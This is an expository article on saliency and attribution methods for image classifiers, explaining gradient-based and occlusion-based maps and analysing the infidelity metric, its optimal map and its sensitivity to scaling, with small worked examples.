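# Scale sensitivity and stability of attribution methods for image classifiers

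## What is an attribution map, and what does it mean for one to be faithful or stable?

An attribution map (or saliency map) gives each pixel or region of an image a number meant to show how much it mattered to one output of an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "goldfish" or "cow". Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap over the photograph and use it to check what the network relies on. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) raises the possibility that a classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them, in which case a good map would highlight the grass.

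Dozens of methods produce such maps, and two methods often give quite different maps for the same image and network. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these disagreements to mathematical choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as an absent pixel.

### From pixels to logits and probabilities

An image enters the network as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, but one number per pixel is enough for everything below. The network computes a raw score for each class $c$, the logit $S_c(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

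$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

Logits can take any value, while the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The probability of "cat" therefore also depends on the other logits. Darkening a pixel can raise it just by lowering the logit for "dog". A map of the logit and a map of the probability describe different functions, and the literature uses both. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the score before softmax, whereas *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines its method for an output between 0 and 1. The formulas below use the logit unless noted otherwise.

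The gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, each giving the rate at which the logit changes as pixel $i$ alone changes. If the derivative at some pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. The result is approximate because the rate may change as the pixel does. Most image networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, and the gradient can jump when a unit's input crosses zero.

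### Maps from the gradient

The simplest attribution map is the gradient itself, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to visualise image classifiers:

$$A_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

A large value means the logit responds strongly to that pixel. Some versions take the absolute value, which loses the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it.

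The gradient can be zero for a pixel that mattered to the output. Sundararajan and Taly's paper gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although $x$ accounts for the whole change in the output from its value at $x = 0$.

Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the value of the pixel:

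$$A_i(x) = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. In the flat example it is still 0, since 2 times 0 is 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also note in *SmoothGrad* that if 0 encodes black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it.

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and Taly's paper, deals with the flat regions by averaging. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference image that stands for the features being absent, and it averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the image before multiplying by the pixel difference:

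$$A_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations. For images they suggest a black baseline, while others use the mean colour, a blurred copy of the image or samples from the training data.

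Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the computation of the gradient. Software computes gradients backwards, from the output layer to the pixels. Let $z$ be the number that entered a ReLU unit on the way forward and $g$ the value that comes back to it from the layer above. The ordinary rule passes $g$ on wherever $z$ was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires $g$ itself to be positive:

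$$g_{\text{passed on}} = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0]$$

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes this as combining ordinary backpropagation with the earlier "deconvnet" of *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which checks only the sign of $g$. The maps are crisp, but their values are no longer derivatives of the class score.

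SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradient maps:

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each value is then an average rate over a neighbourhood of the image. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well, and they saw little change beyond 50 samples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings, with 5 to 20% noise and about 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey's formula takes the absolute value of each gradient before averaging, while the original keeps the signs, so that positive and negative values can cancel. The two versions can give very different maps, which matters when comparing results.

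Grad-CAM works with the last convolutional layer of the network, which consists of a stack of small grids called feature maps, $A^k$, each responding to some visual pattern. The method averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k$, adds up the weighted grids and drops negative values:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

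Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The result marks regions where patterns that favour the class are active. It is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the VGG and AlexNet networks. Interpolation enlarges it to the size of the photograph.

### Maps from covering parts of the image

The remaining methods need no gradients. They change the image, run the classifier again and record the output. Occlusion replaces a patch $P$ with a baseline value, such as grey, and takes the drop in the score as the attribution of the patch:

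$$A_P(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } P \text{ replaced})$$

The map depends heavily on the size of the patch. When Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues occluded one photograph with patches of several sizes in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), only the larger patches produced a map centred on the main subject.

Occluding one patch at a time ignores what happens when several disappear together. LIME and KernelSHAP therefore divide the image into $m$ regions, hide random combinations of them and fit a linear model to the outputs. Write $z_j = 1$ if region $j$ is visible and $z_j = 0$ if a baseline replaces it, and let $x_z$ be the resulting image. The attributions are the coefficients $\phi_j$ that minimise

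$$\sum_z \pi(z) \Big( S_c(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \phi_j z_j \Big)^2$$

LIME chooses the weights $\pi(z)$ so that images close to the original count for more, and $\phi_j$ is then the effect of showing region $j$ in the best linear approximation nearby. KernelSHAP uses one particular set of weights, with $|z|$ for the number of visible regions:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{m - 1}{\binom{m}{|z|} \, |z| \, (m - |z|)}$$

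With these weights and every possible combination of regions, the coefficients equal the Shapley values of game theory. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that region is added, taken over all orders in which the regions could be added. Fifty regions allow about a quadrillion combinations, so in practice both methods use a random sample.

RISE multiplies the image by $N$ random masks $M_j$, which dim some areas and leave others visible, and averages the masks with the class probability as the weight:

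$$A_i(x) = \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_c(x \odot M_j) \, M_j(i)$$

A pixel's value is roughly the average probability of the class when that pixel is visible. A pixel with no influence therefore gets the overall average probability, whereas most other methods would give it zero.

### Completeness, rates and contributions

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

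$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} A_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives each variable ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but gives (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Both maps are complete, and they differ because they compare the same input with different baselines.

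Another distinction matters even more for scoring maps. Ancona and colleagues separate *local* maps, which contain rates, from *global* maps, which contain contributions relative to a baseline. (Elsewhere "local" often means "about a single image", and in that sense every map here is local.) Take an image of two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a linear classifier with the score

$$S(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2, \qquad x = (0.9,\; 0.05)$$

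The gradient map is (1, 10), so the second pixel looks ten times as important. Gradient times input gives (0.9, 0.5), which ranks the first pixel higher. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and one-pixel occlusion also give (0.9, 0.5), because all three methods give the same result on a linear model. Both rankings are correct. The score is more sensitive to changes in the second pixel, but the first pixel contributes more to this image's score because it is bright.

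The two kinds of map require different arithmetic to predict a change in the output. If the second pixel brightens by 0.02, the local map gives a rise of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which is correct. Multiplying the global value of 0.5 by 0.02 gives 0.01, which is twenty times too small, because the global value already includes the pixel's brightness. A global value is the effect of taking the pixel all the way to the baseline, so it needs no multiplication.

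| Method | What one value is | Complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | rate | no |
| SmoothGrad | average rate around the image | no |
| Guided Backpropagation | altered rate | no |
| Gradient × input | contribution, estimated from the rate at the image | only for some models |
| Integrated Gradients | contribution | yes |
| Occlusion | contribution of one patch on its own | not in general |
| LIME | contribution of a region, from a linear fit | not in general |
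| KernelSHAP | contribution of a region, averaged over orders | yes |
| Grad-CAM | weighted activity of the last layer, never negative | no |
| RISE | average probability while the pixel is visible | no |

Sarpong and Commey write that completeness holds for gradient times input only when the model is linear. This is slightly too strict, because completeness also holds for ReLU networks without biases (additive constants) when the baseline is black and encoded as 0.

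Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, conclude that local and global maps should be compared separately. A regression experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) supports this. For three variables with linear effects, the gradient and SmoothGrad consistently gave values close to one. These values are reasonable estimates of the slopes, but they don't show how much each variable added to a given prediction.

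### Faithful, stable and plausible

A map is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model does, which is separate from whether it looks right to a person. A common test of a map is whether its brightest point falls inside a box that a human drew around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that if a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, this test penalises a map that shows it. A map that looks right may also be unfaithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, which has no access to the network, and found them strikingly similar.

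Tests of faithfulness therefore change the image and measure the model's response. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important and measures the area under the class probability curve, where a small area counts as good. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and a large area counts as good. Both use only the ranking of the pixels, whereas infidelity uses the map's values to predict how the output will change and measures the mean squared error of that prediction. In all these tests, the model's score may drop only because an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues identified early.

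Stability is the degree to which a map stays the same when something that should not matter changes, such as invisible noise in the image, the random seed of a sampling method, or a second training run of the same network. One measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the map as the image moves within a small radius. Stability is worth little by itself, since a map that is identical for every image is perfectly stable but uninformative, as Yeh and colleagues point out. Instability also doesn't prove a map wrong, because if the model's behaviour changes sharply between two nearly identical images, a faithful map has to change with it. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that one cannot tell in advance whether the noise in gradient maps reflects how the network classifies or something more superficial.

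### Four meanings of "scale"

Scores for faithfulness and stability depend on scale, a word that covers four separate quantities in this literature.

*Map scale* is the overall magnitude of the map's values. Doubling every value leaves the heatmap looking the same, because plotting code normally rescales the values. Adebayo and colleagues normalise their maps to the range from −1 to 1, and acknowledge that this hides the sum of the attributions, which is what makes Integrated Gradients complete.

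The *units* of the input and output depend on how they are encoded. If pixels are stored as 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same network's gradient is 255 times smaller per unit, but gradient times input is unchanged. The output can be expressed as logits or probabilities.

*Perturbation scale* is the size of the image changes that a metric uses, such as the strength of added noise or the width of a removed square. It is a setting of the test, so one can vary it without changing the map.

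*Noise scale* is the standard deviation $\sigma$ in SmoothGrad, or the corresponding radius in similar methods, and changing it changes the map. An experiment may well use Gaussian noise both to make the map and to test it, so a paper that reports "the noise level" must then specify which one.

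## What does infidelity measure, and which map has the lowest score?

Infidelity is the error that results from using a map to predict how the classifier's output will change. For a map $\Phi$, an output $f$ (such as a logit) and an image $x$, Yeh and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the image, with one number per pixel, drawn from a perturbation distribution that the experimenter chooses. The changed image is $x - I$, so a positive $I_i$ darkens pixel $i$, and $I_i = x_i$ turns it black (if 0 encodes black). $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop in the output. $I^T\Phi = \sum_i I_i \Phi_i$ is the drop that the map predicts, which is each pixel's change times its value in the map, summed over the image. Squaring the difference keeps overestimates and underestimates from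 cancelling. A score of zero means that the map predicts every drop exactly, and the score has no upper limit.

The formula multiplies the map by $I$, so it treats the map's values as rates. For maps of contributions, Yeh and colleagues use perturbations that remove whole pixels, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed pixels' contributions. To score the gradient this way, they first multiply it by the image minus the baseline.

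We can't average over every possible perturbation, so we estimate infidelity from $N$ random samples. For each sample, we draw a change $I$, run the classifier on $x - I$, and compute the squared error. The same runs can score every map of that image, because only the predicted drop differs between maps. The sampling error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the prediction errors are normally distributed around zero, a score from 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 4.5% of its value.

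### From completeness to infidelity

Completeness tests a map with a single perturbation, the removal of the whole image. Ancona and colleagues extended it to parts of the image with a property they call Sensitivity-n. A map has this property if, for every set of $n$ pixels, their attributions add up to the drop in the output when a baseline replaces them. When $n$ is the total number of pixels, Sensitivity-n is the same as completeness. One-pixel occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-n for $n = 1$ by construction.

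A small function shows why a map can rarely satisfy it for every $n$. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2\, x_2, \qquad x = (1, 1)$$

with black (0) as the baseline. The output is 1, and it falls to 0 whether one removes the first pixel, the second or both. Sensitivity-1 therefore requires the map (1, 1), whereas Sensitivity-2 requires two values that add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare, including gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, satisfy the property for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. One number per pixel leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe what pixels do in combination.

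Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how closely each method satisfies it. For each $n$, from one pixel up to about 80% of the input, they removed 100 random sets of $n$ pixels and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the resulting drops in the output, averaged over a thousand inputs from each dataset. Occlusion did best on the smallest sets, but its correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew, and Integrated Gradients did better on larger sets. On one handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, following the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that a single white pixel among many matters little, although removing several together matters a lot.

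Yeh and colleagues changed this test to allow any random perturbation, where Ancona and colleagues had only replaced pixels with zero, and to use mean squared error instead of correlation. Multiplying a map by 10 changes the squared error but not the correlation, so Yeh and colleagues rescale each map by the constant that minimizes its error before scoring it (optimal scaling).

### The map with the lowest score

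Squared error makes the best map easy to find. Write $\Delta = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the true drop and expand the square:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \Phi^T M \Phi - 2\,\Phi^T v + \mathbb{E}[\Delta^2], \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[I I^T], \quad v = \mathbb{E}[I \Delta]$$

This is a quadratic function of the map. Its derivative is zero where $M\Phi = v$, so if $M$ has an inverse, the optimal map is

$$\Phi^* = M^{-1} v$$

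This is ordinary linear regression without an intercept, with the perturbations as inputs and the drops in the output as the values to predict. Yeh and colleagues' Proposition 2.1 gives the same solution in another form. They write the drop as $\Delta = I^T\,\mathrm{IG}(I)$, where $\mathrm{IG}(I)$ is the average gradient on the line from $x - I$ to $x$, and get

$$\Phi^* = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^T]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\big[I I^T\, \mathrm{IG}(I)\big]$$

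Yeh and colleagues describe this optimum as Integrated Gradients with a smoothing operation reminiscent of SmoothGrad. A conference reviewer of their paper called that comparison vague and the optimum a straightforward quadratic minimisation. The comparison with SmoothGrad is exact when the perturbation is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. In that case, $M$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian averages, gives $\Phi^* = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x - I)]$, which is SmoothGrad with the same $\sigma$ and unlimited samples.

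Completing the square shows what the score of any other map consists of:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathrm{INFD}(\Phi^*) + (\Phi - \Phi^*)^T M\, (\Phi - \Phi^*)$$

The first term is the error that remains even for the best map, because the network isn't linear over the range of the perturbations. The second is the distance between the map being scored and the best map. A high score can therefore come from a poor map or from a network that no map of this kind could describe, and one can't tell which from the score alone.

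The matrix $M$ determines how much each part of that distance counts. Its diagonal entries $\mathbb{E}[I_i^2]$ give the average squared change in each pixel, and the others, $\mathbb{E}[I_i I_j]$, measure how far two pixels change together. $M$ has no inverse if the perturbations leave some combination of map values untested, and then many maps share the lowest score. This happens in several ways:

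- A pixel never changes. On MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black, removing a background pixel replaces black with black, so its value in the map has no effect on the score.
- Two pixels always change by the same amount. The score then depends only on the sum of their values.
- The perturbation isn't random at all. $M$ then has rank one, and the score tests only one weighted sum of the whole map.
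- There are too few samples. An estimate of $M$ from $N$ perturbations has rank at most $N$, so fewer samples than pixels can never be enough.

Yeh and colleagues use either a pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest of the tied maps, or add a small multiple of the identity matrix to $M$, which pulls the solution slightly towards zero. For perturbations that remove pixels, they also rewrite the problem. With $z_i = 1$ for a removed pixel and 0 otherwise, the change is $I = z \odot x$ (pixel by pixel), and one can solve directly for the contributions $x \odot \Phi$:

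$$\Phi^* \odot x = \big(\mathbb{E}[z z^T]\big)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[z \Delta]$$

A black pixel no longer causes trouble here, because $z_i$ varies even where $x_i$ is zero.

### How the perturbation selects the method

Yeh and colleagues' next four propositions show that several familiar methods are optimal, each for its own perturbation.

Proposition 2.2 concerns a perturbation that always replaces the whole image with the baseline, $I = x - x_0$. Under this perturbation, every optimal map is complete when multiplied by $I$, meaning that its contributions add up to the total drop in the model's output. The reverse also holds, because infidelity is then a single squared error that is zero exactly when the map is complete in this sense. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values therefore score zero, but so does a map that puts the entire drop on one corner pixel.

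In Proposition 2.3, the perturbation changes one pixel at a time by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The best value for that pixel is $(f(x) - f(x - \varepsilon e_i))/\varepsilon$, where $e_i$ is the vector with 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 elsewhere. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this becomes the partial derivative. The distribution has to include every pixel to recover the whole gradient, a condition the reviewer found missing from the statement. If the perturbation instead removes each pixel completely ($I = x_i e_i$), the best contribution is the resulting drop in $f$, which is one-pixel occlusion (Proposition 2.4).

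Proposition 2.5 states that when random sets of pixels are removed with the KernelSHAP weights, the contributions with the lowest infidelity are the Shapley values. This needs an extra condition, because the weight formula divides by zero when the set is empty or contains every pixel. The empty set can be ignored, since its predicted and true drops are both zero. But removing every pixel would need an infinite weight, which no probability distribution has, so completeness must be imposed separately. Without it, only the one-pixel removals would remain in the two-pixel example, and the optimum would be the occlusion map (1, 1) instead of the Shapley values (½, ½).

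The same example shows how the ranking changes with the perturbation. Both pixels have the value 1 and the baseline is 0, so rates and contributions can be compared directly. The table gives infidelity scores without optimal scaling.

| Map | One pixel darker by 0.01 (× 10⁻⁴) | One pixel removed | Both removed | Each of the three removals equally often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (2, 1) | 0.00005 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.67 |
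| Occlusion (1, 1) | 0.49 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients (⅔, ⅓) | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Shapley values (½, ½) | 1.24 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Least-squares map for the last column (⅔, ⅔) | 0.93 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The gradient has an almost perfect score for the small change but the worst score of the five maps for every removal. The flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues produces the same reversal, because its gradient of zero correctly predicts the effect of small changes but not of full removal. The model and the maps are the same in every column, so the choice of perturbation distribution partly determines which method scores best.

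*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves a general theorem of this kind. Let $d$ be the largest error that the best member of a class of simple explanations, such as linear functions, makes anywhere in the input space. However accurate an explanation from this class is on one neighbourhood of the image, its largest error on some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and defines the new neighbourhood as the straight line from the image to that input. It requires no assumptions about the form of the model. However, if the model is linear, then $d$ is zero and the bound is trivial, and the new neighbourhood may include an image that no camera would produce. The theorem also concerns the largest error, while infidelity is an average.

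The choice of perturbation therefore needs its own justification. Removal is suitable if the user wants to know what would happen if part of the picture were missing, and small noise is suitable if they want to know the effect of slight changes to the pixels. Sarpong and Commey treat the perturbation distribution as a modelling choice that a study should report with its heatmaps.

### Noisy baselines, removed squares and the published scores

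Yeh and colleagues introduced two perturbations of their own. The noisy baseline replaces the image with a reference image plus Gaussian noise, $I = x - (x_0 + \varepsilon)$. They motivate it by the fact that ordinary completeness relies on one fixed baseline and ignores noise in the baseline or the image. It also removes the problem with the inverse, because

$$M = (x - x_0)(x - x_0)^T + \sigma^2\, \mathrm{Id}$$

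and the noise term $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Id}$, a multiple of the identity matrix, gives every pixel some independent variation.

Square removal blanks out one randomly placed square. Yeh and colleagues argue that blanking out scattered pixels removes little information from a photograph, since the neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same content. Their squares had sides of 1 to 10 pixels on MNIST, 1 to 15 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 10 to 30 on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

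Yeh and colleagues averaged each score over 50 images, with 1,000 sampled perturbations per infidelity score. For the optimal maps they drew 20,000 perturbations, a number that puzzled the reviewer but is explained at least partly by the number of unknowns. An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 unknowns, more than the number of samples. To save memory, they merged pixels into blocks of 2 by 2, which leaves 12,544 unknowns at that size.

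The next table gives their results for maps of contributions under square removal, without smoothing. "Square" is the optimal map for this perturbation. The last column is max-sensitivity, estimated from 50 random images that differ from the original by at most 0.1 in any pixel.

| Map | Infidelity, MNIST | Infidelity, CIFAR-10 | Infidelity, ImageNet | Max-sensitivity, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
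| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Guided Backpropagation × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 | 1.09 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – | – |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 | 1.33 |

KernelSHAP has no ImageNet scores because it produced only noise with so many inputs.

The Square map has by far the lowest infidelity on all three datasets because Yeh and colleagues computed it by minimising the error for removed squares and then scored it on removed squares. The noisy baseline gave a similar result for maps of rates on MNIST, where its own optimal map scored 0.51, compared with 2.75 for Integrated Gradients, 4.12 for the gradient and 4.13 for Guided Backpropagation. When Yeh and colleagues used the KernelSHAP perturbation, KernelSHAP had the lowest infidelity. The low scores confirm that the regression works. They also provide an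 estimate of how far the other maps are from the best achievable score, and that distance is large on ImageNet.

Among the maps not fitted to this perturbation, the scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The gradient and Integrated Gradients differ by only 0.01 on ImageNet, which is too little to prefer one, given 50 images and no error bars. Guided Backpropagation has a clear lead there at 0.15, but it ties with the gradient on the other two datasets. Its lead is also odd because Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, cite a proof that Guided Backpropagation essentially reconstructs part of the input, which is unrelated to the network's decision. A map that outlines the objects in a photograph may predict the effect of removing squares fairly well just because squares over an object tend to matter more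 than squares over the background.

The Square map has the lowest infidelity on ImageNet but also the highest max-sensitivity, so the lowest infidelity doesn't guarantee a stable map. Yeh and colleagues scale every map to length 1 before computing max-sensitivity, so it can't exceed 2, and two unrelated (orthogonal) maps are about 1.41 apart. The Square map scores 1.33, which means that the map of a slightly changed image has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 to the original map. Part of this instability may come from the fitting, because using 20,000 samples to estimate about 12,500 unknowns can leave random error in the map. On MNIST, where images have 784 pixels, the Square map was the most stable in the table, at 0.24.

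### Can a map predict well and still divide the credit wrongly?

Deng and colleagues object that a map may predict output changes well without correctly describing how the pixels produced the output. They expand the network's output around the baseline as a Taylor series and sort the terms by the pixels they contain. Terms with only one pixel add up to that pixel's independent effect, and terms with the same set of several pixels add up to that set's joint effect. Each attribution method then amounts to a rule for dividing these effects among the pixels.

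Their example is a classifier for study rooms with the score

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

in which each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have a joint effect of 2 that disappears if any of them is missing. Deng and colleagues propose that a faithful map should account for nearly all terms of the expansion, give each effect only to the variables involved in it, and hand out each effect exactly once. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients meet all three conditions. Occlusion breaks the last one, because it gives the full joint effect to each object involved. Its map for book, desk and lamp is (5, 2, 2), which adds up to 9 although the score is only 5.

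Deng and colleagues then compared these three conditions with infidelity under square removal on two small networks trained on MNIST. Methods that met all three usually had lower infidelity, but they stress that a low score doesn't prove that a method meets the conditions.

We can test the objection on their own example by removing objects and computing the infidelity of different maps. "Every combination" means that each of the seven possible removals is made equally often.

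| Map (book, desk, lamp) | Sum | One object removed | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (5, 2, 2) | 9 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Shapley values (3⅔, ⅔, ⅔) | 5 | 1.78 | 0.95 |
| Least-squares map for every combination (4, 1, 1) | 6 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The objection is correct if only one object disappears at a time, because occlusion then has a perfect score even though it counts the joint effect three times. The triple counting causes errors once objects disappear together. For the desk and the lamp, occlusion predicts a drop of 4 when the true drop is 2, and its average error over all combinations is four times that of the Shapley values. Infidelity can therefore detect overcounting, but only if the perturbations remove the interacting parts at the same time.

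Square removal penalises double counting only among neighbouring pixels. A 10 by 10 square removes 100 adjacent pixels at once, so a map that counts their joint effect more than once makes large errors. But if the desk and the lamp are far apart in the photograph, no single square covers both, so the test removes only one object at a time and misses double counting between them. Removing several squares at once would help.

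Even the richest set of removals only partly answers the objection. The map with the lowest infidelity in the last column adds up to 6, which is again more than the score, and the Shapley values have higher infidelity. When pixels interact, the map that best predicts the effects of removals usually doesn't add up to the score.

A division that misses the second goal is less clearly wrong, because Deng and colleagues' conditions allow more than one division. For the term $x_1^2 x_2 x_3^2$, Integrated Gradients gives the three variables two fifths, one fifth and two fifths, while Shapley values give a third to each, and both meet every condition. Deng and colleagues say that meeting the conditions doesn't make a map ideal. The joint effects also depend on the baseline. In the earlier example $x_1 x_2$, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) turns the joint effect into an independent effect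 of the second pixel. Anyone who calls a division wrong therefore has to name the baseline and the rule for sharing, whereas running the network on the changed image is enough to check a prediction about the output.

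## Why does multiplying a map by a constant change its infidelity?

A map can predict changes in the output only if its values are in the right units. Gradient and Integrated Gradients maps have such units, but Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps don't. Multiplying the values of a Guided Backpropagation or Grad-CAM map by 10 wouldn't alter the displayed heatmap, but it would greatly change the map's infidelity.

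To see how much, multiply a map $\Phi$ by a constant $c$. The predicted drop becomes $c\,I^T\Phi$, and expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{INFD}(c\,\Phi) = c^2 A - 2cB + D$$

$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[(I^T\Phi)^2\big], \qquad B = \mathbb{E}\big[(I^T\Phi)\,\Delta\big], \qquad D = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the true drop, as before. $A$ is the average squared prediction, $D$ is the average squared drop, and $B$ is large when the two tend to be large together. As a function of $c$ this is a parabola, and its derivative $2cA - 2B$ is zero at

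$$\beta = \frac{B}{A}$$

Substituting $\beta$ for $c$ leaves the score

$$D - \frac{B^2}{A} = D\,(1 - \rho^2), \qquad \rho = \frac{B}{\sqrt{AD}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the uncentred correlation between the predicted and true drops, which means we don't subtract their averages first. It lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying the map by a constant multiplies $B$ by that constant and $A$ by its square, so $\rho^2$ stays the same. Multiplying the map by $\beta$ before scoring is the optimal scaling of Yeh and colleagues.

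The raw score, without scaling, is the sum of two errors:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = D\,(1 - \rho^2) + A\,(1 - \beta)^2$$

Multiplying the map by a constant can't remove the first part of its infidelity. The second part comes from the map having the wrong scale, and it is zero when the optimal multiplier $\beta$ is 1. The map with the lowest possible infidelity always has $\beta = 1$, so optimal scaling doesn't change it.

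### Six maps of a two-pixel image

For the linear model $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and the image $x = (1, 1)$, removing one of the two pixels at random lowers the output by 3 or 1, so the mean squared drop is $D = (9 + 1)/2 = 5$.

| Map | $A$ | $\beta$ | Raw infidelity | After optimal scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), exact | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (30, 10), ten times too large | 500 | 0.1 | 405 | 0 |
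| (−3, −1), wrong sign | 5 | −1 | 20 | 0 |
| (1, 3), wrong order | 5 | 0.6 | 4 | 3.2 |
| (1, 1), constant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 0), blank | 0 | – | 5 | 5 |

The map (30, 10) has the right order and ratio of pixel values, yet its raw score is by far the worst, worse even than the blank map's. Any map scores worse than the blank map when its values are more than twice their best size, that is, when $\beta$ is between 0 and ½. The map (6, 2) is exactly at this limit and ties with the blank map at 5. Comparing the raw scores of Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients may therefore mostly measure how large their maps' values are.

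After scaling, no map can score worse than a blank one, because the multiplier $c$ can always be set to 0. The blank map's score, $D$, is therefore the highest possible scaled score, and other scaled scores mean little without it. In Yeh and colleagues' results for removed squares on CIFAR-10, the unsmoothed gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all scored between 15.99 and 16.03. The scores would be this close together if all three were near $D$, in which case the maps would predict the effect of removing the squares barely better than a blank map. Reporting $D$ with the scores would show whether this is the case.

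After scaling, the constant map predicts a drop of 2 for either pixel, which is the average drop, and this removes four fifths of the error. Scaling also removes some of the error for the wrongly ordered map, because that map correctly predicts that removing pixels lowers the score. The correlation in Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-n test is stricter because it subtracts the averages. By that measure, the wrongly ordered map has a correlation of −1 and the constant map has none.

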